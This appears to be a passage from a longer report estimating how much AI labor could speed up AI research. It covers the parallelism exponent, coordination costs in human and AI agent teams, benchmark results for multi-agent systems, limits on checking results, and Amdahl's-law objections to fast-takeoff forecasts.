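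This helps to explain a disagreement about how close AI companies were to doubling their pace in the spring of 2026. Anthropic said that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40 if that uplift was 4. Greenblatt was very skeptical and put the requirement at about 5, while he understood the AI Futures Project's model to need about 8. Anthropic's figure is close to the table's 39, so a weight on labor at the bottom of Greenblatt's range is enough to produce it without an unusual formula. But Anthropic had not published its reasoning, and Greenblatt suspected that the 40 might not refer to a true labor uplift.

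Kwa's figure is about 3.5, compared with Greenblatt's 5.3, because Kwa calculates the uplift needed to double only the pace of research and development, while Greenblatt's target also includes the progress that comes from larger training runs. Kwa uses Greenblatt's power of 0.55, so the gap doesn't reflect a disagreement about labor.

Company budgets provide the best evidence on the weight. If a company spends its money efficiently, an input's weight should equal its share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. With a weight of one-third and s at one half, doubling overall progress would require an uplift of 27. An uplift of 12 would produce a pace of only 1.6, which is close to the part of METR's estimate that is due to AI. But budgets reflect what companies believe about the value of researchers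 and chips, and a share calculated before coding agents became common may no longer apply.

There is more evidence on the software share, but the estimate depends on the assumed growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, software's share was about 0.4 if software efficiency grew threefold a year and about 0.6 if it grew tenfold. Greenblatt's two-thirds is reasonable if software efficiency grows tenfold a year and training compute now grows only threefold.

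Dividing progress into separate software and computing shares may be a mistake. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many software improvements bring large gains only in very large training runs. If they do, part of what the calculation counts as software progress would have been impossible without more computing power, and speeding up software research while training runs grew at the old rate would achieve less than any number in the table implies.

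### A faster pace and a labor uplift

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress due to AI, the AI Futures Project's figure for Anthropic, is much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

If labor has a weight of one half and software supplies half of progress, a labor uplift of 1.7 (researchers becoming 1.7 times as productive) makes software progress 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.15 times as fast. In a year, a company would make about 14 months' worth of progress at its old pace, compared with more than 20 months' worth if its overall pace were 1.7 times as fast. To reach that pace through labor alone, it would need software to progress 2.4 times as fast, which requires a labor uplift of about 5.8. With Greenblatt's newer values, the necessary uplift is about 3.7, still more than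 twice 1.7.

The gap between the increase in effective labor and the resulting speedup in progress widens at higher speeds. The research organization Forethought estimates that AI able to automate AI research would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If labor and computing power count equally, an eightfold speedup requires 64 times as much effective labor, and a 32-fold speedup requires about 1,000 times as much. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

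The idea production function also helps to avoid the opposite mistake of treating all growth in research effort as an increase in pace. As ideas become harder to find, keeping the same pace takes more effort. Chipmakers needed 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of their chips, and Anthropic has always needed more computing power each year to keep its pace. Kwa considers a case in which Anthropic's computing power grows eightfold in two years while its labor uplift reaches 3.5, and calculates that its research would progress 5.1 times as fast. Its research effort would be 5.1 times as large, but its pace would rise by less, because some of the increase would only offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

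## Diminishing returns to working in parallel

The idea production function uses research labor minus duplicated work, which could be most of the total for a large AI workforce. Even if a company organized a thousand AI copies perfectly, with no time lost to meetings or management, they would do far less than a thousand times as much useful work as one copy. Some would repeat others' findings, and some would have to wait for others to finish before they could do anything useful.

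How much diminishing returns matter depends on the baseline. Comparing a thousand AI copies with one researcher requires subtracting all the work lost to duplication. But a thousand human researchers also duplicate one another's work, so a thousand equally able copies would fall behind them only if the copies duplicated more.

### Duplication and dependence

Suppose ten copies try ten different routes to the same result, and each route has an independent 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one copy succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Because a second or third success adds little, ten copies are about 3.2 times as useful as one. Ten more copies would raise the chance only to 99.9%.

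People have often reached the same result without knowing of each other's work. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for a telephone with the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such inventions and discoveries.

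These cases show that duplication happens even when few people are working on a problem, but they don't show what share of all research it wastes. A scientist who learns that a rival has published may drop the work and leave no record of it, which hides some duplication. A second discovery also isn't a complete waste, since it helps confirm the first.

Copies of one AI model could overlap more than Darwin and Wallace did, because the copies all have the same training. Narayanan argues that ideas become more alike over time when everyone uses the same or similar models, though he thinks it is too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI for research. A company can partly counteract this similarity by giving its copies different instructions and starting points.

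Adding researchers helps less when some of the work depends on earlier results. Darwin and Wallace, for example, had both read Thomas Malthus's essay on population, and neither could have built on it before it was written. Suppose a project has 1,000 one-day tasks in ten stages of 100, and each stage needs the results of the one before. One researcher would take 1,000 days, and a hundred would take ten. A thousand would also take ten days, because only 100 tasks can be done at a time and the other 900 researchers would be idle. The project could finish sooner only if the researchers worked faster. A hundred researchers working at ten times normal speed would finish in a day.

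### The parallelism exponent

Economists usually summarize these losses in one number, the parallelism exponent λ. For researchers who all work at the same speed:

effective labor = (number of researchers)^λ

If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the work takes four times the staff, and if λ is 0, extra researchers add nothing.

The exponent comes from the same model as the idea production function. Jones (1995) built that model in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* to correct earlier ones, which predicted that economies with more researchers would grow faster, contrary to the record of industrialized countries. One of his changes was to raise the number of researchers to a power to allow for duplicated work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. The standard example is a patent race, in which several companies may pay for the same research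 when only one can win the patent.

Estimates of λ vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published statistical estimates of how the output of new knowledge responds to research resources. The average was about 0.2, so doubling the resources produces only about 15% more new knowledge. The paper found some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research resources by labor, so 0.2 may be too low for the number of researchers.

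People who model AI research mostly use higher values of λ. Forethought uses 0.6, at which doubling the staff gives 52% more effective labor. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland assume diminishing returns roughly equivalent to a λ of 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. Greenblatt has described 0.4 as around the harshest value he had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. A thousand copies would provide 4 times as much effective labor as one at a λ of 0.2, 16 times at 0.4 and 63 times at 0.6.

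Greenblatt and Lifland's falling exponent is more realistic than a constant one. In the ten-route example, going from one copy to two raises the chance of success by 70%, a λ of 0.77. Going from ten copies to 20 raises it by 3%, a λ of 0.04. An exponent that economists estimate from staff growing by a few percent a year may therefore be much too high for a company that multiplies its workforce by a thousand.

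History also can't easily separate λ from β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experiments are left out, Jones's model implies that progress eventually settles at a steady rate:

long-run growth rate = λ × growth rate of the number of researchers ÷ β

A field where λ and β are both 0.6 grows at the same rate as one where both are 0.2, so their long-run records would look alike. But if each field suddenly had 30 times as many researchers, the first would speed up 7.7-fold and the second only twofold. Forethought considers the evidence on the ratio of the two better than the evidence on λ or β alone, so it varies them separately. It multiplies λ by the weight on labor and lets the product range from 0.15 to 0.6. If that weight is one half, the bottom of the range corresponds to a λ of 0.3. The top would need a λ above 1, so it makes sense only if labor has a larger weight.

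Even a precise estimate for human researchers might not apply to AI. When a company expands quickly, its later hires are usually less able than its first ones, which may partly explain a low λ. AI copies don't get worse as their number grows. Copies within one company also don't have to hide their work from each other, whereas rival companies do. Both differences suggest a higher λ for AI, but the copies' ideas are similar, which suggests a lower one.

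### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

An AI workforce can be faster as well as larger, and it matters a great deal whether λ applies to both. Forethought imagines a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. A simple count gives 30 × 30, or 900 times the labor. If λ is 0.6 and applies only to the number of copies, the increase is:

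30 × 30^0.6 ≈ 231

If λ applies to speed too, the increase is 900^0.6, or about 59.

| λ | Increase in labor if λ applies to headcount only | Increase if λ applies to speed too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59 times | 3.9 times |
| 0.4 | 117 times | 15 times |
| 0.6 | 231 times | 59 times |
| 0.8 | 456 times | 231 times |
| 1 | 900 times | 900 times |

At low values of λ, whether λ applies to speed matters more than its exact value. If speed is exempt, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.2 cuts the increase in labor by a factor of about 4. Applying λ to speed as well, at 0.2, cuts it by another factor of 15.

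Forethought's work treats speed both ways. Its simple estimate of the initial speedup exempts speed from the discount, and with a labor weight of one half, software would progress about 15 times as fast. Its main equation raises all research effort to the power λ, which would make the speedup 7.7. The two treatments conflict less than they appear to, because Forethought measures later improvements in AI by the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. At a λ of 0.6, doubling every copy's speed is as useful as having 3.2 times as many copies, so a gain in speed would count for more before the discount is applied.

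There is good reason not to apply these diminishing returns to speed. If everyone in a field worked and thought 30 times as fast, and their equipment kept up, they could do the same work in a thirtieth of the time, with no more duplication than before. Adding people can increase duplication, because each newcomer may repeat something that someone else is already doing.

The exemption applies only to λ. Experiments may not keep up with the researchers, and a company that is much faster than the rest of its field can't rely on outsiders to make useful discoveries in time. Its researchers may also gain less and less from thinking longer about each experiment.

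If diminishing returns apply to the number of copies but not to their speed, a company should prefer a few fast copies to many slow ones. At a λ of 0.6, 900 copies at human speed provide 59 times one researcher's effective labor, 30 copies at 30 times human speed provide 231 times, and nine copies at 100 times human speed provide 374 times. Without diminishing returns, each would provide 900 times. In practice, the advantage of fast copies would be smaller because running a model faster tends to use computing power less efficiently.

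### Speed and population

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that research benefits much more from additional time than from additional people. He described time as "serial causal depth", the ability of events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and the transistor's inventor needed someone else to have discovered electricity first. Computers can perform sequential steps much faster than people. Yudkowsky estimated that the longest possible conversation over the past 150,000 years would contain about 10¹² statements in sequence, while a 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ steps in a day.

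As evidence, he pointed out that Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. Research cost it about 17% of sales, so doubling the staff would have been difficult but possible. The example suggests that λ is below 1. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would finish in half the time for the same total wages, and Intel would have had a strong reason to hire them. But the example doesn't show how far below 1 λ is. Intel also needed factories, and the researcher Carl Shulman suggested to Yudkowsky that the company might have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

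Yudkowsky also noticed that many laboratories close at night. If instruments limited progress, laboratories would run them around the clock, as happens with particle accelerators. He inferred that progress in most fields depends more on how fast researchers think than on their equipment, so researchers who never slept would speed it up. But he doubted that faster hardware would be a major continuing source of AI progress, because the speed at which chips carry out sequential steps had barely risen since 2004. He thought better algorithms could reduce the number of steps a thought requires.

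Yudkowsky claimed that science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. In his view, the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though it had vastly more scientists in the later period. He admitted that he was judging most fields from a great distance. He also cited Kasparov's chess game against thousands of online opponents, but he later noted that Kasparov had been reading their discussions during the game, which makes it weaker evidence than it first appeared.

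Yudkowsky considered three explanations for the slow progress of science. Research problems might be getting harder just as quickly as fields add people, science might depend on long chains of discoveries, or human institutions might waste most of the extra effort. He doubted the first because he couldn't see how fields would coordinate their hiring to match the growing difficulty. In Jones's model they don't have to, because if the number of researchers grows at any steady rate, progress eventually settles at a steady rate too. The roughly constant pace Yudkowsky described is therefore weak evidence about λ, since a high β could also produce it.

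He favored the explanation about institutions. He suggested, for example, that an organization might have room for only one to five "heroes", and that everyone else concludes there is no fame left to win. He admitted that this idea was not overwhelmingly plausible. But if human institutions are the main problem, AI could avoid much of the loss.

The difference between speeding up researchers and adding more of them is also why Cotra compares Anthropic's tenfold labor uplift to a time warp rather than a tenfold increase in staff. At a λ of 0.6, ten times the staff would provide only four times the effective labor. To match researchers who were ten times as fast, a company would need 10^(1/λ) times as many researchers.

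For a research staff of 1,000, that comes to about 46,000 people if λ is 0.6, 316,000 if it is 0.4 and 100 million if it is 0.2. The last figure is roughly nine times the number of researchers in the world. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people. Her view is therefore very plausible if λ is low and less certain if it is 0.6, although finding 46,000 equally good researchers would be extremely hard.

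### The slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment that doesn't require choosing a value for λ at the start. They consider how much worse a company would do with fewer, slower researchers, and use that to judge how much better it would do with more, faster ones. The three imaginary companies have different amounts of time but the same total computing power, listed in the table in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

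| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, as after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

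NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 AI copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If so, he argues, AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects full automation to speed up progress only slightly has to explain why losing so much labor would slow it greatly when gaining even more would hardly help.

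The two steps differ in size to allow for diminishing returns. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff. With an exponent of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, the two differences in headcount have about the same effect, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3.

The production function gives similar results. If the exponent of 0.3 doesn't apply to speed and labor has a weight of one half, NormalCorp would progress about 12 times as fast as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 13 times as fast as NormalCorp, before counting differences in ability. If the exponent also applied to speed, AutomatedCorp would be only about 3.2 times as fast as NormalCorp. Some discount may be appropriate, because the 50-fold speed includes an allowance for better coordination and for handing easy tasks to weaker models, as well as faster thinking.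 It also includes a factor of three for working around the clock, but that is a real gain in sequential time.

The most serious objection in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* is that a company that had always worked under SlowCorp's limits would have developed different methods. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and can't finish an ordinary training run in a week. Present-day researchers would struggle there because their methods suit a very different balance of labor and computing power. A company used to those limits would have designed training runs that finish in a day and automated much of the tuning. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter had no idea by how much.

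This weakens the argument because AutomatedCorp has 50 years of working time to adapt its methods, so it wouldn't suffer a matching shock. Greenblatt and Lifland note that the computing power used in AI research had already grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, so no narrow balance between labor and chips can be essential. The commenter replied that the growth had been gradual enough for researchers to adapt.

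Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and whose machine-learning researchers are only as good as our median ones. To them, NormalCorp would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. They argue that the step from the aliens to NormalCorp should bring gains similar to those from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, unless there is reason to think human speed is special. This version avoids the objection because the aliens would have had time to develop suitable methods. But it is a much weaker appeal to intuition, because hardly anyone has a reliable sense of how far behind such aliens would be.

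Another commenter accepted the general argument but thought a tenfold speedup was more likely than a 20-fold one. The commenter suggested that running 1,000 AI research groups at once might produce "the same 20 insights 50 times". Greenblatt replied that even with a λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would be as useful as making the original staff five times as fast, and that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times as fast. With the average λ of 0.2 that Sequeira and Neves found, the extra workers would only be as useful as making the original staff 2.2 times as fast. AutomatedCorp would then progress about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, almost entirely because its researchers think faster.

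## The cost of coordinating many researchers

Researchers have to coordinate their work even if they never repeat one another's. Someone must divide the problem, brief the people working on each part, settle disagreements and check results before anyone relies on them. Ten researchers with separate tasks could still lose much of the week to meetings about how their results fit together.

Coordination losses are different from duplication, but the two are hard to tell apart in data. Statistical estimates of λ, the parallelism exponent, are based on comparing a field's inputs with its output, so they already include coordination losses. Subtracting a further allowance for meetings after applying such an estimate counts the same loss twice.

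### Brooks's law

The software engineer Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim known as Brooks's law. Newcomers produce little until experienced staff have taken time to train them, and everyone then has more colleagues to keep informed. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of ten has 45 and a team of 1,000 has 499,500.

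Suppose everyone on a team works 40 hours a week, and each pair of colleagues spends half an hour of that keeping each other informed. The table compares this team with a hierarchy, in which each person talks only to their manager and the people they manage, so n people need only n − 1 links.

| Team size | Pairs | Useful hours a week if everyone talks to everyone | Useful hours a week in a hierarchy |
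|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 190 | 196 |
| 10 | 45 | 355 | 391 |
| 20 | 190 | 610 | 781 |
| 40 | 780 | 820 | 1,561 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 630 | 2,341 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 40 | 3,121 |

Without a hierarchy, the team gets the most done with about 40 people, and 80 people do no more than one person alone. With a hierarchy, coordination takes at most 2.5% of the time. Real hierarchies are less efficient than that, because managers lose detail when they summarize and decisions have to wait for busy people.

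Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that the number of pairs counts possible links, most of which people may never use. It is therefore a worst case. Brooks's law is also about projects that are already late. In a ten-year research program, newcomers have plenty of time to make up for the time spent training them.

### Human research teams

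*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study scientists and AI agents together as teams, cites a 2007 finding by Wuchty and colleagues that a team-written paper is 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to be highly cited. This figure doesn't account for the number of people who worked on each paper. If five people could write five solo papers in the time they need to write one together, they would be about four-fifths as likely to produce a highly cited paper working separately as working together.

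In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans compared the work of small and large teams using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Small teams more often produced work that later authors cited without also citing the work it built on, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so who joins each kind of team explains only part of it.

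Coordination could explain some of this, since thirty people can agree on a familiar idea more easily than on a strange one. Funders may also prefer to spend large grants on safe projects. If agreement is the problem, a company with 10,000 AI copies might get more new ideas from 2,000 separate teams of five than from one large organization. But citations are only an indirect measure of how new an idea is.

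### How AI copies might coordinate

AI groups avoid most of the onboarding time behind Brooks's law, because a company can teach one agent its code and methods and then copy it. But after the copies have worked on different tasks for a day, each has new information that the others need.

AI agents can exchange information very quickly. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to work in teams whose members can read one another's full records of thoughts and actions. The paper assumes that an agent reads 15,000 tokens a second. At that speed, it could read a 500,000-token record, the average length of a run on METR's RE-Bench, in about 33 seconds, while a person would need about 25 hours. But in a group of 1,000, an agent would need more than nine hours to read everything its colleagues wrote in a day, so large AI groups also need summaries and managers.

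Copies of one model also have no rival careers, so they have no reason to fight over credit. Zarov and colleagues rewarded each team as a whole, and during training the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to about 60%.

However, a shared reward did not make the agents trust one another. Zarov and colleagues also had groups of eight play a "stag hunt", in which each agent can take a small guaranteed payoff or try for a larger one that they get only if at least six try. The share who tried for the larger payoff fell from 98% to 56% over training. The agents expressed more worry about whether the others would join in, but no more self-interest. Rules can help with this. In a different game, where agents could punish those who contributed too little to a common fund, contributions stayed at 94–97% of the maximum throughout training.

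The most serious worry about copies is that they share blind spots. Suppose each reviewer of a result misses 20% of errors. Three reviewers who miss errors independently would together miss only 0.8%, but three copies that miss the same errors would still miss 20%.

Using different models as reviewers doesn't automatically make a team better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a manager scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while those without a manager scored 2 points higher. The weaker models may have lowered the scores, so a mix of equally strong models could still do better.

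Errors can also spread from one agent to another. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed discussions between AI agents on subjects such as medicine, finance and coding. Many of the failures began after the agents first saw one another's answers. Some groups agreed too early, and others suppressed a correct answer from a minority. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often discussion does harm. Human committees also make these mistakes. Pitre and colleagues recommend protecting minority answers and checking the evidence before a group concludes.

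Kim and colleagues found that agents amplified errors less when a manager checked their work. By their measure of the extra work that errors cause, agents working separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for agents under a manager. The effect on final results was much smaller: teams failed at about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

### When adding agents helps

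*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of AI agents often gain very little on popular tests. It collected more than 1,600 records of work by seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 kinds, which came from bad system design, misunderstandings between agents, or poor checking of the result. These categories describe what goes wrong in teams, but measuring the cost of coordination requires comparing a team with a single agent.

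Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams in 260 setups. Each setup used one of nine models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either alone or in one of four kinds of team. The agents in a team worked separately, debated as equals, reported to a manager, or reported to a manager while also talking to each other. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total computing budget, so team members had to share what a single agent could use alone.

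| Kind of task | Single agent's success rate | Change in success rate with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's rate, and each range covers the four kinds of team. The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

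The benefit of a team depended mainly on whether its members could divide the task. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's filings while others looked at its operations and the news. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft, although only the crafting was necessary.

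Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The single-agent success rate can't fully explain when teams help, since single agents did about equally well on financial analysis and command-line tasks, but teams greatly improved results on only one of them.

Coordination took up more of the fixed token budget as teams grew. The number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, rose roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. With more than three or four agents, each had little of the budget left for its own reasoning. But the budget averaged only 4,800 tokens, about a hundredth of what models used in RE-Bench. A company that adds an AI researcher would normally also supply more computing power to run it, so these results understate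 the benefit of adding agents.

Zarov and colleagues tested teams made up of a manager and up to two, four or eight specialists, all running on the same model, and let larger teams use more computing power. They also tested a single agent that had to produce as many tokens as the largest team before submitting its answer.

| Test | One agent | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 4 | Up to 8 | One agent with as many tokens as the largest team |
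|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench Advanced) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% |
| Hard software tasks (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% |

Adding specialists kept improving results on professional work, while proofs and software did best with small teams. On the tests where the largest team beat one agent, giving that agent as many tokens as the team recovered about four-fifths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from the extra tokens rather than from using several agents.

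The teams scored about the same as the single agent with the same number of tokens, but took about a third of the time. For example, they took 48 minutes per mathematical proof instead of 132. A threefold speedup from up to nine agents corresponds to a λ of about 0.5, including all losses from duplication, waiting and coordination. These times were calculated from assumed processing speeds, and the model used was well behind the frontier.

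Models may be able to learn to coordinate better. Two other models, which had not trained in this team system, each did worse as teams than alone on 12 of 16 tests. Zarov and colleagues caution that the models may have done worse because the software was unfamiliar, rather than because they cannot coordinate.

### How coordination costs grow

Zarov and colleagues also measured coordination during long software and trading tasks. It took 12% of working time in teams of a manager and one specialist, and 30% with eight specialists. If every agent had needed a link with every other, each taking as much time as the first, nine agents would have spent 96% of their time coordinating. Coordination time seemed to grow much more as it would in a hierarchy. The teams had developed one during training, with managers increasingly hiring a lead engineer who built most of the product while others tested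 and reviewed it. Brooks had recommended a similar arrangement, the "surgical team", for human programmers.

Coordination was not the only limit on output. After subtracting time spent on coordination, two agents had the working time of 1.76 full-time agents and nine had that of 6.3, about 3.6 times as much. Yet the nine agents wrote only about 2.3 times as much code. Many tasks had a fixed specification, which left less for additional agents to write. On open-ended tasks, where many approaches could work, the nine wrote about 3.9 times as much code as the two. Lines of code are a crude measure of output, though, since a larger team may just write longer programs.

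Some coordination is worth the time it takes. The teams that communicated least and those that communicated most both scored below average. The best amount of communication for large teams was 15–20% of working time, less than they usually spent.

Wu and colleagues tested groups of up to 32 agents on building web applications. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, while tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose. They interpret eight as the most efficient size, but tokens per agent don't measure how much the agents achieved or how well they did it. The experiment is better evidence for the high token use of large groups than for eight as the right number of researchers.

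### Larger groups and the checking of results

Much larger groups can help if the task suits them. Zarov and colleagues describe tests in which Anthropic gave teams of between one and 100 Claude Opus 5.5 agents 24 hours to work. Scores rose with team size, but the gains shrank as teams grew. On one task, translating mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean, about a dozen agents in the 100-agent team began managing the rest without being assigned that role. In another project, 16 agents building a compiler stopped gaining from parallel work when they all ran into the same bug.

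In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents proved in 88 hours that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This shows that a very large group of agents can do important research, but not how much their number helped, because OpenAI didn't try the problem with a single agent. People also did some of the coordination, by choosing which version of the problem each group worked on, moving agents between problems and passing on insights.

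Checking results can become the most time-consuming part of coordinating many researchers. For *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents short descriptions of research areas in optimization and physical science and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced so many papers, notes and proofs that Gusev and Bernal Neira expected to need months to review them all. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but could not yet say how much of the rest was correct or new.

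If each agent produces one result a day and a person needs an hour to check it, one researcher can supervise at most eight agents in an eight-hour day. A ninth would produce a result that nobody has time to check, so the pace of trustworthy work wouldn't rise even if the agents coordinated perfectly.

Automatic checking can remove this limit in mathematics. Finding the Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours, and putting it into Lean and checking it took only another 17. Someone must still confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended claim, but they don't need to verify every step. Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean, and AI reviewers could miss the same errors as the agents whose work they review.

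### Coordination costs and the baseline

A collective baseline already includes these costs. When a company or field produces a certain amount of work, that is what remains after its meetings, management and review. Multiplying up from one researcher leaves them out. If people and AI copies are equally able and work at the same speed, and we ignore duplication, then:

AI group's output ÷ human group's output = (AI copies ÷ people) × (share of AI time left after coordination ÷ share of people's time left)

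Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who spend 30% of their time coordinating, so it gets 700 researchers' worth of work. A thousand AI copies that also lost 30% of their time would do the same amount. They would do 29% more if they lost only 10%, and 43% less if they lost 60%. Multiplying one researcher's output by 1,000 gives 1,000 researchers' worth of work in every case, because it leaves out coordination time.

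Correcting for time lost to coordination can change whether AI passes a worldwide baseline. OpenAI's computers could run 1.9 times as many AI researchers as there are human researchers worldwide, based on the RE-Bench conversion. If people lose 30% of their time to coordination and AI loses 80%, the AI researchers would do about 0.54 times as much work as the human ones.

Yudkowsky expects the correction to favor AI, because he thinks civilization combines its minds very inefficiently. Based on a simple count of the world's neurons, matching humanity would take about 10²⁶ computing operations a second. He argues that the true figure is far lower because most people aren't scientists, and those who are have to sleep, spend years in school, do paperwork and explain things slowly in speech. He concludes that a moderately well-funded project might be able to buy as much computing power as humanity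 effectively applies to the relevant problems.

Yudkowsky's main example of poor coordination, Kasparov's chess win over an online team of thousands, also shows that the members' work added up to something. Most of them were much weaker players than Kasparov, but Yudkowsky acknowledges that the team played far better than its strongest member could have alone. Kasparov needed 62 moves and four months to win, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

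Several of these inefficiencies could apply to AI too. Yudkowsky credits Robin Hanson with the rule of asking why AI wouldn't face an obstacle similar to each one humans face. Humanity can't spend all its time on research because it has to support itself, and AI companies likewise use much of their computing power to serve paying customers. Today's agents also communicate mostly in text, so they can't simply transfer a state of mind to one another. Some of the human inefficiency is also useful. Educating people separately is slow, but it produces people who make different mistakes.

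Time is the easiest inefficiency to count. If the world's 10.7 million full-time-equivalent researchers each work 40 of the 168 hours in a week, and spend half of those directly on research problems, they do as many hours of research as 1.3 million minds working nonstop. An AI workforce of equal ability and speed would need 1.3 million copies to match those hours if coordination took no time, or about 1.8 million if coordination took 30% of its time, as it did for Zarov and colleagues' nine-agent teams.

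## Experiments, computing power and other limits on research speed

A drug company with a million perfectly coordinated AI researchers would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. AI can greatly speed up the thinking in a project without shortening its experiments, which then take up nearly all of the project's time.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

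overall speedup = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

Here f is the fraction of the original time that stays the same, and s is how many times as fast the rest becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 10 of which go to an experiment that nobody can shorten. If AI does the other 90 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, a speedup of 5.3. If AI does that work 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, a speedup of 9.2. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so the speedup can never exceed 10.

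The law applies to the length of one project. A laboratory that runs ten such experiments at once gets ten results in the same ten days. A fixed delay therefore limits a whole field only if researchers need each result before they can plan the next experiment, or if they can't afford to run more experiments at once.

### The objection to *AI 2027*

The forecast behind *AI 2027* depends on very large speedups in software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated in *Takeoff Forecast* that AI would make this progress 5 times as fast once it could outdo the best human coders, and 25 times as fast once it could outdo the best AI researchers. Their estimate rises to 250 times for AI vastly better than those researchers, and to 2,000 times for AI much better than people at every cognitive task.

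Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that very large speedups in AI development require AI to accelerate almost every part of the work. Under Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speedup is impossible if more than 0.05% of the work stays at its old pace. AI development includes running experiments, collecting data, designing tests and checking safety, and Newman expected some of these activities to be hard to automate.

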